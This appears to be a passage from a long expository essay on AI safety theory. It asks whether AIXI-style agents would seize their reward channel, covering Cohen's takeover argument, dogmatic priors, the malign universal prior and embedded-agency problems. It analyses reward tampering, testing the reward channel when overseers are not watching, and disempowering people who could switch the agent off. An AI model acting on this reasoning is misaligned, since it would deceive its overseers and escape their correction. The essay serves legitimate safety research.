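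But the magic box makes tampering look less risky than it usually would be, because covering the camera doesn't lower the number on the box. A human judge would probably object, and a distal hypothesis about a human judge would predict that. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives an earlier version of the argument that does involve people. The reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford, and the agent weighs a "wireheading" model of the world against a benign one. The benign model presumably gives a low value to taking over the keyboard, because doing so wouldn't satisfy the operators. An ordinary Bayesian agent still gains from testing which model is right, but it now risks losing reward if the benign model is true.

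### The six assumptions

The 2022 argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen has restated several times in slightly different words. In plain terms:

| | Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A very advanced agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for how its environment works. | The agent considers μ-prox. |
| 2 | It understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts rationally on that. | Being unsure gives it a reason to test. |
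| 3 | It has no large built-in bias towards μ-dist. | μ-prox is likely enough to be worth testing. |
| 4 | A test costs little, whichever hypothesis is true. | The agent goes ahead with the test. |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument could rule out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it. | Some plan would secure the reward channel permanently. |
| 6 | A very advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. | People can't stop the plan. |

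The first four assumptions lead the agent to believe μ-prox, and the last two make that belief disastrous for everyone else. Someone who accepts only the first four should expect a machine that tampers and gets caught. Cohen largely agrees, saying that an agent that did anything alarming without first taking over the world would be switched off, so small-scale tampering would be a poor way to collect reward over the long run.

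AIXI satisfies assumptions 1 and 2 by definition. Its mixture contains every computable hypothesis from the start, and its formula counts the value of the information an action will reveal. Cohen has to argue for both assumptions because he wants his conclusion to cover machines that people might build. To support assumption 1, he imagines an agent playing a series of new video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to spend the first few attempts guessing what earns points and testing its guesses. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he adds that if people can work out possible explanations of where reward comes from, a very advanced agent will notice them too.

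Cohen supports assumption 2 by comparing two agents. An agent that thinks one explanation is a billion times more likely than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, shouldn't spend time on a test. An agent with a long future, two comparably likely explanations and an easy test should obviously run it. Cohen still lists this as an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* judges each plan by the worst outcome that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. Suppose that tampering is worth 1 under the wireheading model and 0.1 under the benign one, while honest work is worth 0.6 under both. The pessimistic agent values tampering at 0.1 and honest work at 0.6, so it keeps working. It never learns which model is right, because it would have to tamper to find out.

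Assumption 4 is harder to assess. Denying it means claiming that none of the agent's possible actions is a test that risks little reward, and Cohen puts the burden of proof on whoever makes that claim. That is reasonable if the agent is a robot that has hands and is left alone. But the test also has to avoid alarming the operators, because Cohen himself says they will try to switch the agent off if they see something alarming, and an agent that believes μ-prox may be true has a great deal of future reward to lose. Holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera risks little reward only if nobody is watching or the people watching see nothing unusual in it.

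Cohen has also acknowledged that the list leaves out the assumption that the test is possible. The argument needs this assumption because an agent that receives no further rewards can't perform a test. He justified the omission by treating an impossible experiment as one with infinite cost, which brings it under assumption 4.

### Chess boards and the real world

Cohen acknowledges that Assumption 3 can fail. For an agent that has only ever seen chess boards and played chess, the distal hypothesis is that the world is a chess board and reward comes from winning. The proximal hypothesis has to describe planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen thinks such an agent would assume the distal hypothesis and make no effort to test it. Testing it would also be hard, because the agent can only move pieces and would have to send messages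 to its human observers through odd pawn moves.

μ-dist has a much smaller advantage for an agent that works in the world at large than for a chess player. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chess hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, that a description of the world detailed enough to contain computers takes 100,000, and that picking out the memory cell takes another 60. For the chess player, μ-dist is 99,060 bits shorter, which no realistic amount of evidence would overcome. For a household robot, both hypotheses include the 100,000-bit description, because the robot has to predict kitchens, people and machines. If it takes 50 bits to pick out the intended source of reward and 60 to pick out the memory cell, μ-dist is only 10 bits shorter, which favors it by about 1,000 to one. That may still be enough to deter an agent with little time left, but a few surprising rewards could close the gap.

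In the box-and-camera example, the comparison may even favour μ-prox. AIXI's programs have to predict the camera image as well as the reward. A program that has already computed the image can read the reward off it, whereas one that follows μ-dist also has to locate the box in its model of the room.

Cohen gives further reasons to expect advanced agents to satisfy assumption 3. The assumption doesn't require a bias towards μ-prox, only that the agent has no bias against it strong enough to dismiss it without evidence. An agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses so readily would probably be dogmatic about other things too, and worse at its job. Cohen also expects small, closed worlds to become less appealing. Today a person identifies a narrow puzzle worth solving, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and sets a program to work on that alone. A very advanced agent could identify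 such puzzles itself, so operators with goals in the real world would have little reason to confine it to one.

The point about closed worlds is a forecast of what people will choose to build, and Cohen doesn't treat assumption 3 as certain. In deliberately optimistic estimates, he gave a 25 per cent chance that it would fail for at least 35 per cent of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the problem, and a 3 per cent chance that it would fail for at least 90 per cent of them.

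One of his interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested creating the bias deliberately. During training, the designers could hold the paper in front of the camera themselves and tell the agent that the resulting reward didn't count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell it somehow, perhaps by pressing a button. μ-prox then becomes "reward equals the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which fits the training data as well as before but is slightly longer, while μ-dist stays the same length. Cohen agreed that enough complications of this sort might make the agent ignore μ-prox altogether, and said he would like to see people investigate it.

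### An agent that stops experimenting

The experiment happens only if the agent chooses to run it. Genewein and colleagues contrast AIXI with agents that receive a bonus for seeing anything new. AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

AIXI can stop exploring too early. Hutter conjectured in 2004 that its average performance would come to match the best possible in every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Aslanides describes this informally as the agent deciding at some point that its current way of acting is good enough. AIXI's predictions do become accurate on-policy, meaning in situations that arise from the actions it actually takes. But an agent that explores too little won't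 learn about other parts of its environment, even if they would bring it more reward, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Those parts could include a reward channel that the agent has never touched.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a worked example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to its having already come, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later steps. Each step's reward counts nine-tenths as much as the previous step's. Always playing safe is worth 0.5, and trying the risky action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore early on. If it tries the risky action at step 100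 and gets nothing, that rules out every step up to then, and the probability that the risky action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent plays safe from then on and never finds out if the risky action starts giving rewards at step 500.

If the risky action is an attempt to tamper with the reward channel, the example describes an agent that gives up after one failure, even though tampering would have worked later.

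Some other agents are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any computable environment. The same paper shows that this guarantee forces them to keep trying everything, because one more attempt at anything might lead to maximal reward for ever. With probability 1, any event that they could bring about either happens or eventually moves out of their reach. The paper's example is the destruction of the agent, but covering the camera would also qualify. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever, and successful tampering might break that assumption. But the conclusion holds for every such agent known at the time, even without the assumption.

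In 2014 an anonymous specialist on AIXI replied to a critic who had argued that AIXI would damage itself out of ignorance. The specialist imagined AIXI controlling a robot that receives its rewards by radio, and accepted that it might learn to hack the signal, as people take drugs. But its designers could at first treat it like a child, giving it very bad rewards whenever it tried anything of the kind and deceiving it where necessary. The specialist thought this might be easier than raising a teenager, because AIXI explores no more than is rational. AIXI isn't guaranteed to behave near-optimally, and the specialist saw this as an advantage, because the robot might settle on a view of the world that matched everything it saw but was wrong about the things it never tried. The specialist thought that strategies existed to keep this up indefinitely, but that they might be very hard to carry out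 over long periods.

The plan has a weakness, which is that the punishments don't help the robot tell the two hypotheses apart. Suppose that a judge types in the robot's score, and types 0 whenever the robot reaches for the keyboard. The robot's reward is the score the judge thinks it deserves on the distal hypothesis, and whatever number someone types on the proximal one. Both predict a 0 here, so the punishments don't change the odds between them. The robot learns only what happens when it reaches for the keyboard while the judge is there to respond. If it gives the proximal hypothesis significant weight, it holds back because it expects the judge to catch it, and that reason disappears when the judge leaves the room or the robot becomes strong enough that being caught doesn't matter. Punishment works better if the robot comes to believe a cruder rule, such as "touching the keyboard always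 brings 0", because it then never touches the keyboard and never gets the evidence that would refute the rule.

The designers also have to prevent accidents, because an accident can give the robot the same evidence as an experiment. Suppose the judge makes one slip in 1,000 scores, saying that a job was badly done while typing a 9, and the robot sees which key goes down before the reward arrives. A distal hypothesis that allows for one slip per 1,000 scores gives this whole sequence a probability of at most 0.999⁹⁹⁹ × 0.001, or about 1 in 2,700. The proximal hypothesis predicts every reward from the keys, so the robot's odds move towards μ-prox by a factor of at least 2,700, even though it hasn't tampered with anything. But the slip shows only that reward follows the judge's keystrokes and not the judge's opinion, which leaves open whether a key pressed by the robot would count as well. Until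 the robot presses a key, or sees someone other than the judge press one, its belief about this depends on how much weight it gave each possibility at the start.

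## How the prior and the hypothesis class change the answer

AIXI's prior depends on which universal Turing machine its designer chooses, and any universal machine is allowed. For pure prediction, the choice matters little. If a 200-bit compiler translates one machine's programs for another, each program grows by at most 200 bits, and the number of extra wrong guesses about a deterministic sequence is at most a fixed multiple of 200. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Changing the machine can permanently change AIXI's behaviour, because AIXI may never take the actions that would correct its beliefs. So no theorem can show that AIXI would seize its reward channel under every universal prior.

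### An agent that never leaves its routine

A policy is a complete rule that gives an action for every possible history. Take any policy π that a computer could follow, and any ordinary universal mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that copies ξ exactly for as long as the agent does what π prescribes. At the first departure, ν switches to a reward of 0 and stays there for ever, which they call hell. They then build a new mixture in which ν has most of the weight:

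$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The new mixture is still universal because the second term gives every computable environment some weight.

While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. The same stalemate holds between μ-dist and μ-prox before any test, but here one of the hypotheses predicts disaster for an agent that runs the test. On a scale where 1 means full reward for ever, leaving π is worth at most

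$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, hell has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Leaving is worth at most 0.0099, even if ξ gives probability 1 to the maximum reward for it. The agent therefore does better by staying with any routine whose expected reward under ξ is more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

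They don't discuss reward tampering, but π can be any computable policy, so their theorem covers policies that tamper and policies that don't:

| Policy π | What AIXI does under the matching prior |
|---|---|
| Do the task and leave the reward channel alone | Works, and never tests the channel |
| Do nothing | Stays idle, if idleness earns a little reward |
| Predict only every third bit correctly | Earns 1/3 per bit, less than it would by guessing at random |
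| Go straight for the reward channel | Tampers, if ξ expects the attempt to earn more than ε |

To use the first row as a safety measure, the designers would need a complete program for doing the task, with a response to every possible history. Anyone who had that program could run it without AIXI. A looser rule, which Leike and Hutter don't consider, would also work. Under this rule, ν switches to hell only when the agent takes an action that some computable test flags as tampering. Leike and Hutter's proof carries over, and the agent can find its own way of doing the task as long as some unflagged course of action is worth more than ε. The difficulty is writing the test, which must recognise tampering from the record of actions and percepts alone, including methods the designers never thought of.

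The dogma can also fail. AIXI abandons π once it expects almost no reward from following it, because it then has little to lose. An operator who punished the agent with a long run of zeros could therefore lead it to try the experiment that the prior was meant to prevent. An accident could have the same effect if a fault made the robot take an action outside π, its record of actions showed this, and a positive reward still arrived. ν gave that reward a probability of 0, so the agent would rule out ν and be left with only the ordinary mixture.

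Leike and Hutter's other construction makes an agent indifferent between its actions if it counts reward only up to cycle m. On the machine they define, every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. With one cycle and two levers, every program in which only the left lever gives reward has an equally long counterpart in which only the right one does, so both levers have the same average reward. The same holds for every action up to cycle m. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer working or tampering, and what it does depends on how it breaks ties.

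### Would a natural machine restore the argument?

Nobody is likely to pick one of these machines by accident, and Leike and Hutter say that both should count as unnatural. The argument for reward seizure might still hold for natural machines, if someone could say which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do this by modeling a process in which universal machines simulate one another, with short compilers more likely than long ones. He looked for a probability distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but none exists.

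Another approach is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines that have short compilers to and from it. This rules out the indifferent machine for any long-lived agent, because running the reference machine's programs on it takes m extra bits, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude, because with ε = 0.01 running those programs on it takes only 7 extra bits. The compiler in the other direction mainly has to describe the reference machine and π, and "do nothing" is a very short policy, so the rule would admit some of the simplest dogmas. As Leike and Hutter point out, the rule also only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

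A better reason to doubt that an ordinary machine would be dogmatic is that opposite hypotheses should be about equally long. Unless someone designed the machine around a particular policy π, "reward falls to 0 for ever if the agent stops following π" should take about as many bits as "reward rises to 1 for ever if the agent stops following π". They would roughly cancel out, and the decision would depend on more ordinary hypotheses about cameras, keyboards and people who object. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof. Leike and Hutter's theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that some universal priors prevent tampering, not that a typical one does.

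Their result also qualifies the claim that AIXI is the best agent on average. The claim holds only if the average uses the same universal prior that AIXI plans with. If the average uses a different universal prior, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

More exploration would make the agent's behavior depend less on the choice of machine. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration, eventually matches the best possible performance on average over time, whatever the machine. But Leike and Hutter note that it has to explore even where it expects disaster, so threats, including true ones, would do little to keep it away from its reward channel.

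### When no hypothesis contains the reward hardware

Switching to a different universal machine changes the weights of hypotheses but never sets one to zero, whereas narrowing the hypothesis class gives zero weight to every hypothesis it excludes. For example, an agent in a simulated grid world might consider only the possible layouts of the grid, none of which includes the computer that stores its score. AIXI in the same position would also consider hypotheses that include the computer, though these might start with only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of hypotheses that describe only the grid.

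At first the two agents would behave almost identically. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ adds almost nothing to the value of any plan. Now suppose a bug in the simulation occasionally raises the score. The hardware hypothesis predicts each of these rewards, and the grid hypotheses give each one a probability of 1/1,000.

| Surprising rewards so far | AIXI's odds of hardware against grid | The restricted agent's odds |
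|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10⁻³⁰ | 0 |
| 5 | About 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |
| 10 | Roughly even | 0 |
| 12 | About 800,000 to 1 | 0 |

Evidence can overcome a very small prior weight but not a weight of zero. The restricted agent therefore has to treat the surprises as noise or choose the layout that fits them least badly. But a class this narrow is practical only in closed worlds like the chess player's.

An agent can still tamper with its reward signal when none of its hypotheses describes the hardware. Suppose that MC-AIXI-CTW, the runnable version of AIXI built on context trees, controls a robot, and that one of the robot's ten actions knocks a loose wire against the reward terminal, so that the register reads 1. After a few accidental knocks, a tree that predicts a reward of 1 after that action fits the data well, even though it doesn't represent the wire or the register, and the agent repeats the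 action.

A short tree does limit what the agent can foresee. It gives the agent little reason to expect a reward from an action it has never tried, whereas a model of the circuit would. It also can't represent some schemes with delayed rewards. If the reward rises 50 cycles after an action and the agent's observations in between show no trace of that action, a tree that looks back 20 cycles can't connect the two. A small hypothesis class is therefore better at preventing planned tampering than at preventing the agent from repeating tampering it discovered by accident.

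Limits on the length and running time of programs, like those in AIXItl, have a less obvious effect. In the discussion under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one participant favoured a version of Solomonoff induction with such limits. Its total prediction error stays within a bound set by the length of the best predictor that the limits allow. Another objected that a time limit will usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation. The first replied that scientists also use approximations that take little computation instead of full simulations.

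An approximation of Solomonoff induction that uses little compute may be enough for tampering. A program only has to read the digits in the camera image and copy them to represent the hypothesis that reward equals the number in the image. Predicting what people will do when they find a piece of paper over the lens takes much more computation. A tight time limit might therefore leave an agent able to predict the benefits of tampering but not the consequences of getting caught.

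### Predicting reward without simulating the world

AIQI, the universal agent that Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, predicts the return of each possible action instead of running candidate worlds forward as AIXI does. The return is the discounted total of the rewards over the next H cycles. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability τ it takes a random action.

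AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors, which take the history and a proposed action and give a probability for every possible return. The agent reweights them by Bayes' rule as actual returns come in. Since it can calculate the return on an action only after H cycles, it learns from returns spaced at least H cycles apart.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected return eventually stays within a chosen margin ε of the best possible return from the agent's current situation. By an earlier result they cite, no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this in every computable environment when ε is below 1/4. Their proof assumes that AIQI's hypothesis class includes the correct predictor of AIQI's own returns.

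The paper draws no conclusions about reward tampering, but if its theorem's assumptions hold, an AIQI agent can end up tampering without ever simulating the world. Suppose honest work is worth 0.8, seizing the reward channel would be worth 0.99, the opportunity never disappears, and ε is 0.1. An agent that worked honestly forever would always fall 0.19 short of the best possible value, which the theorem rules out. If honest work is worth 0.95 instead, the shortfall is only 0.04, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent remaining honest.

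The theorem gives no estimate of how long this would take. If ε is 0.1 and each cycle's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the previous one's, Kim and Lee's conditions allow at most one random action in 10,000. With ten actions available, a particular action then comes up at random about once in 100,000 cycles. The chance that a particular sequence of five, starting at any given cycle, comes up purely at random is 1 in 10²⁵. AIXI could find a five-step plan in its model before trying any of it. AIQI would need predictors that generalise from other experience, or it could learn the plan backwards. Once it learns that the last step brings reward, it predicts a higher return for the step before, and so on back to the first.

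AIQI might also simulate the world indirectly, although Kim and Lee call it model-free because it doesn't maintain a separate model of the environment. If its hypothesis class is broad enough, one of its return-predictors could be a program that simulates the room, the camera and the register and adds up the resulting rewards. If that program made the best predictions, it would come to dominate the mixture. Kim and Lee don't make this point, though they suggest that AIQI may help clarify which parts of the theory matter for safety.

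### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

Some of the universes that AIXI considers would contain intelligent beings. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such beings could manipulate the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior, which would make the prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a very short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years.
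2. Some of these universes evolve beings with goals. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. He estimates that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and a method of reading an output from the grid might take 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for such universes.
3. If the beings discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that programs simulating their universe carry weight in predictions made elsewhere.
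4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would read as its output, and write accurate predictions of our data there. The program then survives every comparison with the data.
5. When someone is about to use the prior for a decision they care about, they write whatever will produce the outcome they want.

A hypothesis can do some reasoning of its own. For any statistical model that meets certain computability conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct a program in the mixture that acts as a Bayesian learner. The probability it assigns to any string of data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian answer. But this learner has no goals, and the malign-prior argument depends on beings that have them.

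The beings' program also competes with a plain program that simulates our universe and reads off our camera's data. The plain program needs many bits to pick out our camera from everything else in the universe. The beings can save some of those bits by predicting only data that matter to them. Xu guesses that they would concentrate on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, those whose reference machine gives the beings' universe a short description. He also guesses that only one decision in 1,000 would be important enough to influence. Together, these guesses give the beings' program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, or a factor of a billion to a trillion. The conclusion depends heavily on these figures, which no measurement supports.

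In AIXI's case, the beings would predict rewards as well as observations. Their program might match every percept up to a certain day, then predict a reward of 1 for ever if AIXI builds a machine they want and 0 for ever if it does anything else. Suppose every other hypothesis assigns a value of 0.95 to seizing the reward channel and 0 to building the machine. AIXI would then build the machine if the beings' program had more than about 49 per cent of the weight. It would still be maximising its expected reward, but it would serve the beings' goals instead of securing its own reward channel.

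If the promised reward didn't arrive, AIXI would rule out the program, though the machine might already be running by then. False threats are safer for the beings than false promises. If their program predicts a reward of 0 forever once AIXI touches its reward channel, and AIXI therefore leaves the channel alone, no percept will ever contradict the prediction. This has the same effect as a dogmatic prior, but doesn't require anyone to choose an unusual universal Turing machine.

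One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to mislead must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the program contains no separate instruction to mislead, because the change follows from the beings' goals. Another objection is that different civilisations would want different things, so their influence would cancel out. He answers that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe might outweigh all the others. Even a hundred equal rivals could each act with a 1 per cent chance and so get a hundredth of the prize on average.

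*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a harder problem. The beings have to understand the prior well enough to control its predictions without being powerful enough to use it themselves. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. But for exact Solomonoff induction the gap is as wide as possible, because the beings live inside a computable program and the prior is uncomputable. They would have to rely on approximations.

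Wyeth previously rejected the malign-prior argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a camera attached to a decision-maker rather than from, say, the inside of a star, so the plain hypothesis needs bits to specify the camera. A hypothesis that describes a universe whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers already includes part of that specification.

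Wyeth still doubts the argument because it depends on so many assumptions about the other universe. That universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care about influencing universes that they can't otherwise reach. He argues that their hypothesis should gradually lose weight as important decisions pass without interference. Wei Dai, who raised the early objection to AIXI in 2002, had suggested that the beings could avoid this by abandoning each simulation after interfering in it and starting another from an untouched copy. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Leike and Hutter proved what a dogmatic prior would do, but nobody has proved that the beings' programs would gain enough weight, so his guess is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

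If the argument works, it may not depend on Solomonoff induction. David Matolcsi claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. A reviewer of Xu's essay also thinks the problem would affect any agent that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own inputs and actions, and can reason well enough about who might be simulating it.

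Xu discusses two changes to the prior that might help. One is to penalise a program's running time as well as its length (BoMAI's prior penalises memory instead). If the penalty is the logarithm of the number of steps, a program that runs for 2³⁰⁰ steps loses as much weight as if it were 300 bits longer. This would count against universes that take a very long time to produce intelligent life, but also against an accurate simulation of our own universe from the Big Bang. The other change is to let very detailed historical data determine the choice of universal Turing machine. The beings would then have to simulate that history precisely to find out which machine to target. But the designers would lose control over the choice of machine, and so over any bias for or against tampering in the agent's starting weights.

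## An agent that models the world but not itself

AIXI considers environments that turn actions into percepts, but its formula puts the computation that picks the actions outside those environments. Researchers call the line between the two the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems this separation causes, contrasts such agents with embedded agents, whose computation is part of the world they act on. An embedded agent has to reason about itself as another physical system with modifiable parts.

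The reward channel reaches the boundary between AIXI and the environment it models. Whether AIXI can plan to take control of the channel, and then keep it, depends on which side of that boundary the plan has to act on.

### Following the reward inward

Something could interfere with the reward at any point between the judge and AIXI's choice of its next action.

| Point on the path | Example of interference | Can AIXI's environments represent it? |
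|---|---|---|
| Judge | The robot deceives the judge | Yes |
| Button | The robot presses it | Yes |
| Wire | The robot clips a battery to it | Yes |
| Input register | Radiation flips a bit before the agent reads the number | Yes |
| Computation | Heat makes the processor pick the wrong action | Only indirectly, as a change in what actions do |
| Computation | An anvil crushes the processor | Only indirectly, as percepts that stop or never change again |

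The judge, button, wire and register all act before the agent reads its percept, and an AIXI program only has to predict that percept. A battery attached to the wire is therefore no harder to represent than a photograph taped over a camera, so the boundary between agent and environment does not protect the reward channel.

The computation is different because the formula is defined as if the computation will always succeed. Each later max in the formula is the value of the best action available in that cycle, as if the agent were certain to choose it. No term represents the chance that the agent will choose badly because its processor is hot, or that it won't choose at all.

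### Input bits and memory bits

A critic and a defender of AIXI made much the same division in an online exchange in 2014. The defender imagined a motherboard in a room with a mirror, with sensors and actuators wired to a box that performs Solomonoff induction. The agent learns how the room works from the light that reaches its camera, and it sees the camera and wires in the mirror. It gets the induction box wrong, because no program can reproduce the box exactly, but everything attached to it follows computable physics. The defender concluded that the agent would hack its input registers to raise its reward. The critic agreed that AIXI would use radiation to flip bits on its own input channel.

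The critic and the defender disagreed about whether the agent would learn that its behavior depends on its hardware. The critic said that AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI, might notice that the contents of its memory chips match the results of its induction. But it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, because in its model it will keep acting like AIXItl whatever happens to the chips. The defender expected experience to correct this. Programs that simulate a robot very like AIXI would predict well, so the agent would give them more weight and in effect learn that it has a body.

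The defender then worked through the calculation and found a gap. AIXI sets the simulated robot's output voltage from outside at every step, however faithful the simulation is. The simulated physics carries the effects of that voltage from the output wire through the room and back to the input wire, but never from the input wire through the processor to the output wire. Even if a laser cuts the simulated processor in half, the simulated arm still follows AIXI's outputs.

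That is true of one kind of program, but the mixture contains others. One simulates the same room but adds a rule that the arm stops responding to commands once something has cut the processor. If the rule takes 30 bits to write, this program starts with about a billionth of the weight of the one without it. Experience could make up that difference, but the most direct evidence would arrive only after the laser has cut the processor.

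Another participant proposed a way to let AIXItl rebuild its own robot. The agent outputs a complete program for the machine, the machine runs it to the end, and then a backup copy of AIXItl reloads. This lets the agent change nearly everything about the robot, but it still has no control over the backup, and its model does not include the possibility that it might die.

### The anvil problem

Critics illustrate the missing self-model with a robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox grants that the gap could be seen as a detail that any abstraction leaves out, but argues that researchers who want to build general AI need a correct account of self-analysis and self-modification.

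The anonymous specialist who in 2014 compared training AIXI to raising a teenager didn't accept the criticism, arguing that any learner, human or not, may not know that a falling anvil is harmful before trying it. The specialist also argued that AIXI doesn't need a special concept of death. If its percepts stop, that is in practice the same as seeing a black image and receiving the worst possible reward forever, and AIXI considers that possibility along with every other computable one.

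The specialist gave a similar answer about tampering with the robot's body. Suppose someone rewires the robot so that, from cycle 718 onward, the command for the left arm moves the right arm. An environment with this change is computable, so AIXI's mixture contained it from the start. When the agent gives the left-arm command and sees the right arm move, it assigns more weight to environments with the new wiring. The same applies to a computable change to the sensors. AIXI can't learn an uncomputable change, but no other agent can either.

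This answers the criticism for damage to limbs and sensors. It also covers a ruined processor, provided the damage scrambles the robot's actions in a computable way. AIXI can then predict the consequences without knowing that the processor produces its choices. But AIXI can represent a disaster without having a reason to expect one, and the anvil problem is mostly about what the agent expects before the anvil falls.

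By a colleague's account, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. He points out that people long believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. One objector replied that pain protects people, and that those who can't feel it blind themselves, jump off roofs and lose limbs to untreated sores. Designers could give a robot similar protection by lowering its reward whenever it is close to being damaged, and AIXI would learn to avoid those situations long before it understood why they were dangerous. But this pain arrives through the reward channel, so an agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum has also switched off its pain.

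### A robot in a radioactive room

It is harder for an agent to learn about damage to its own computation than about damage to a limb. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

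The problem is that the agent's history records the action it took, not the action its formula chose. Suppose that AIXI's formula picks "right", a flipped bit turns this into "left", and the robot hits a wall. The history then contains the action "left" followed by a collision. Any program that correctly represents the wall's position predicts that collision, so nothing in the history counts as a surprise. The agent treats the error as if a clumsy friend had been holding the controller of a video game. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game, and the agent assumes that it will be the one playing from now on.

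In a made-up example, a job in the room takes five actions, radiation spoils each one with a probability of 20 per cent, and one wrong action ruins the job. Finishing it is worth 1, and a safe job elsewhere is worth 0.6. The chance of five correct actions is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the robot should take the safe job. AIXI still values the job in the room at 1, however often it has failed there, and so chooses it.

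Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, that recalculates at every step which actions it would have chosen in the past and uses those as its action history. If radiation changes its choice of "right" to "left", its history will contain the choice "right" followed by a view of its own body moving left. Because this is unexpected, the agent gives more weight to environments in which radiation scrambles actions. If engineers briefly and harmlessly interfered with its processor, it would have grounds to expect much worse from an anvil falling on it. Fox reports a claim that redefining AIXI along these lines may fix the anvil problem in practice.

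Wyeth takes a similar view of the Heating Up game, an older example in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack it open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. The researcher Nate Soares used the game to argue that AIXI can't handle such a situation, because it doesn't know that its thinking happens in hardware. Wyeth thinks the example is weak because a practical approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs would learn that some of them are followed by heat and a ruined prize, just as it learns what follows any other action. AIXI has real trouble only if the heat changes its decisions, because it plans its decisions and never predicts them.

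Fixing this fault makes reward seizure a bigger problem, because the agent can still tamper with the reward channel and now has reasons to protect the processor it needs to keep tampering.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more radical repair removes the special status of actions. Joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI, applies Solomonoff induction to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so one program has to account for both. Wyeth and Hutter prove theorems about this variant in their paper on embeddedness failures. They wrote it because Wyeth had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and found none.

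Ordinary AIXI treats its action as an input to every program it uses as a hypothesis about the world, so the action does not change their weights. Joint AIXI also treats the action as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives probability 0.9 to the agent pressing its own reward button while the other gives 0.1. When joint AIXI evaluates pressing the button, it gives the first hypothesis nine times the weight of the second. Considering a tampering plan therefore changes its estimate of what kind of world it is in.

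The agent's actions come from an uncomputable calculation, so no program in the mixture generates the whole sequence. The usual guarantee that predictions become accurate therefore no longer applies. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

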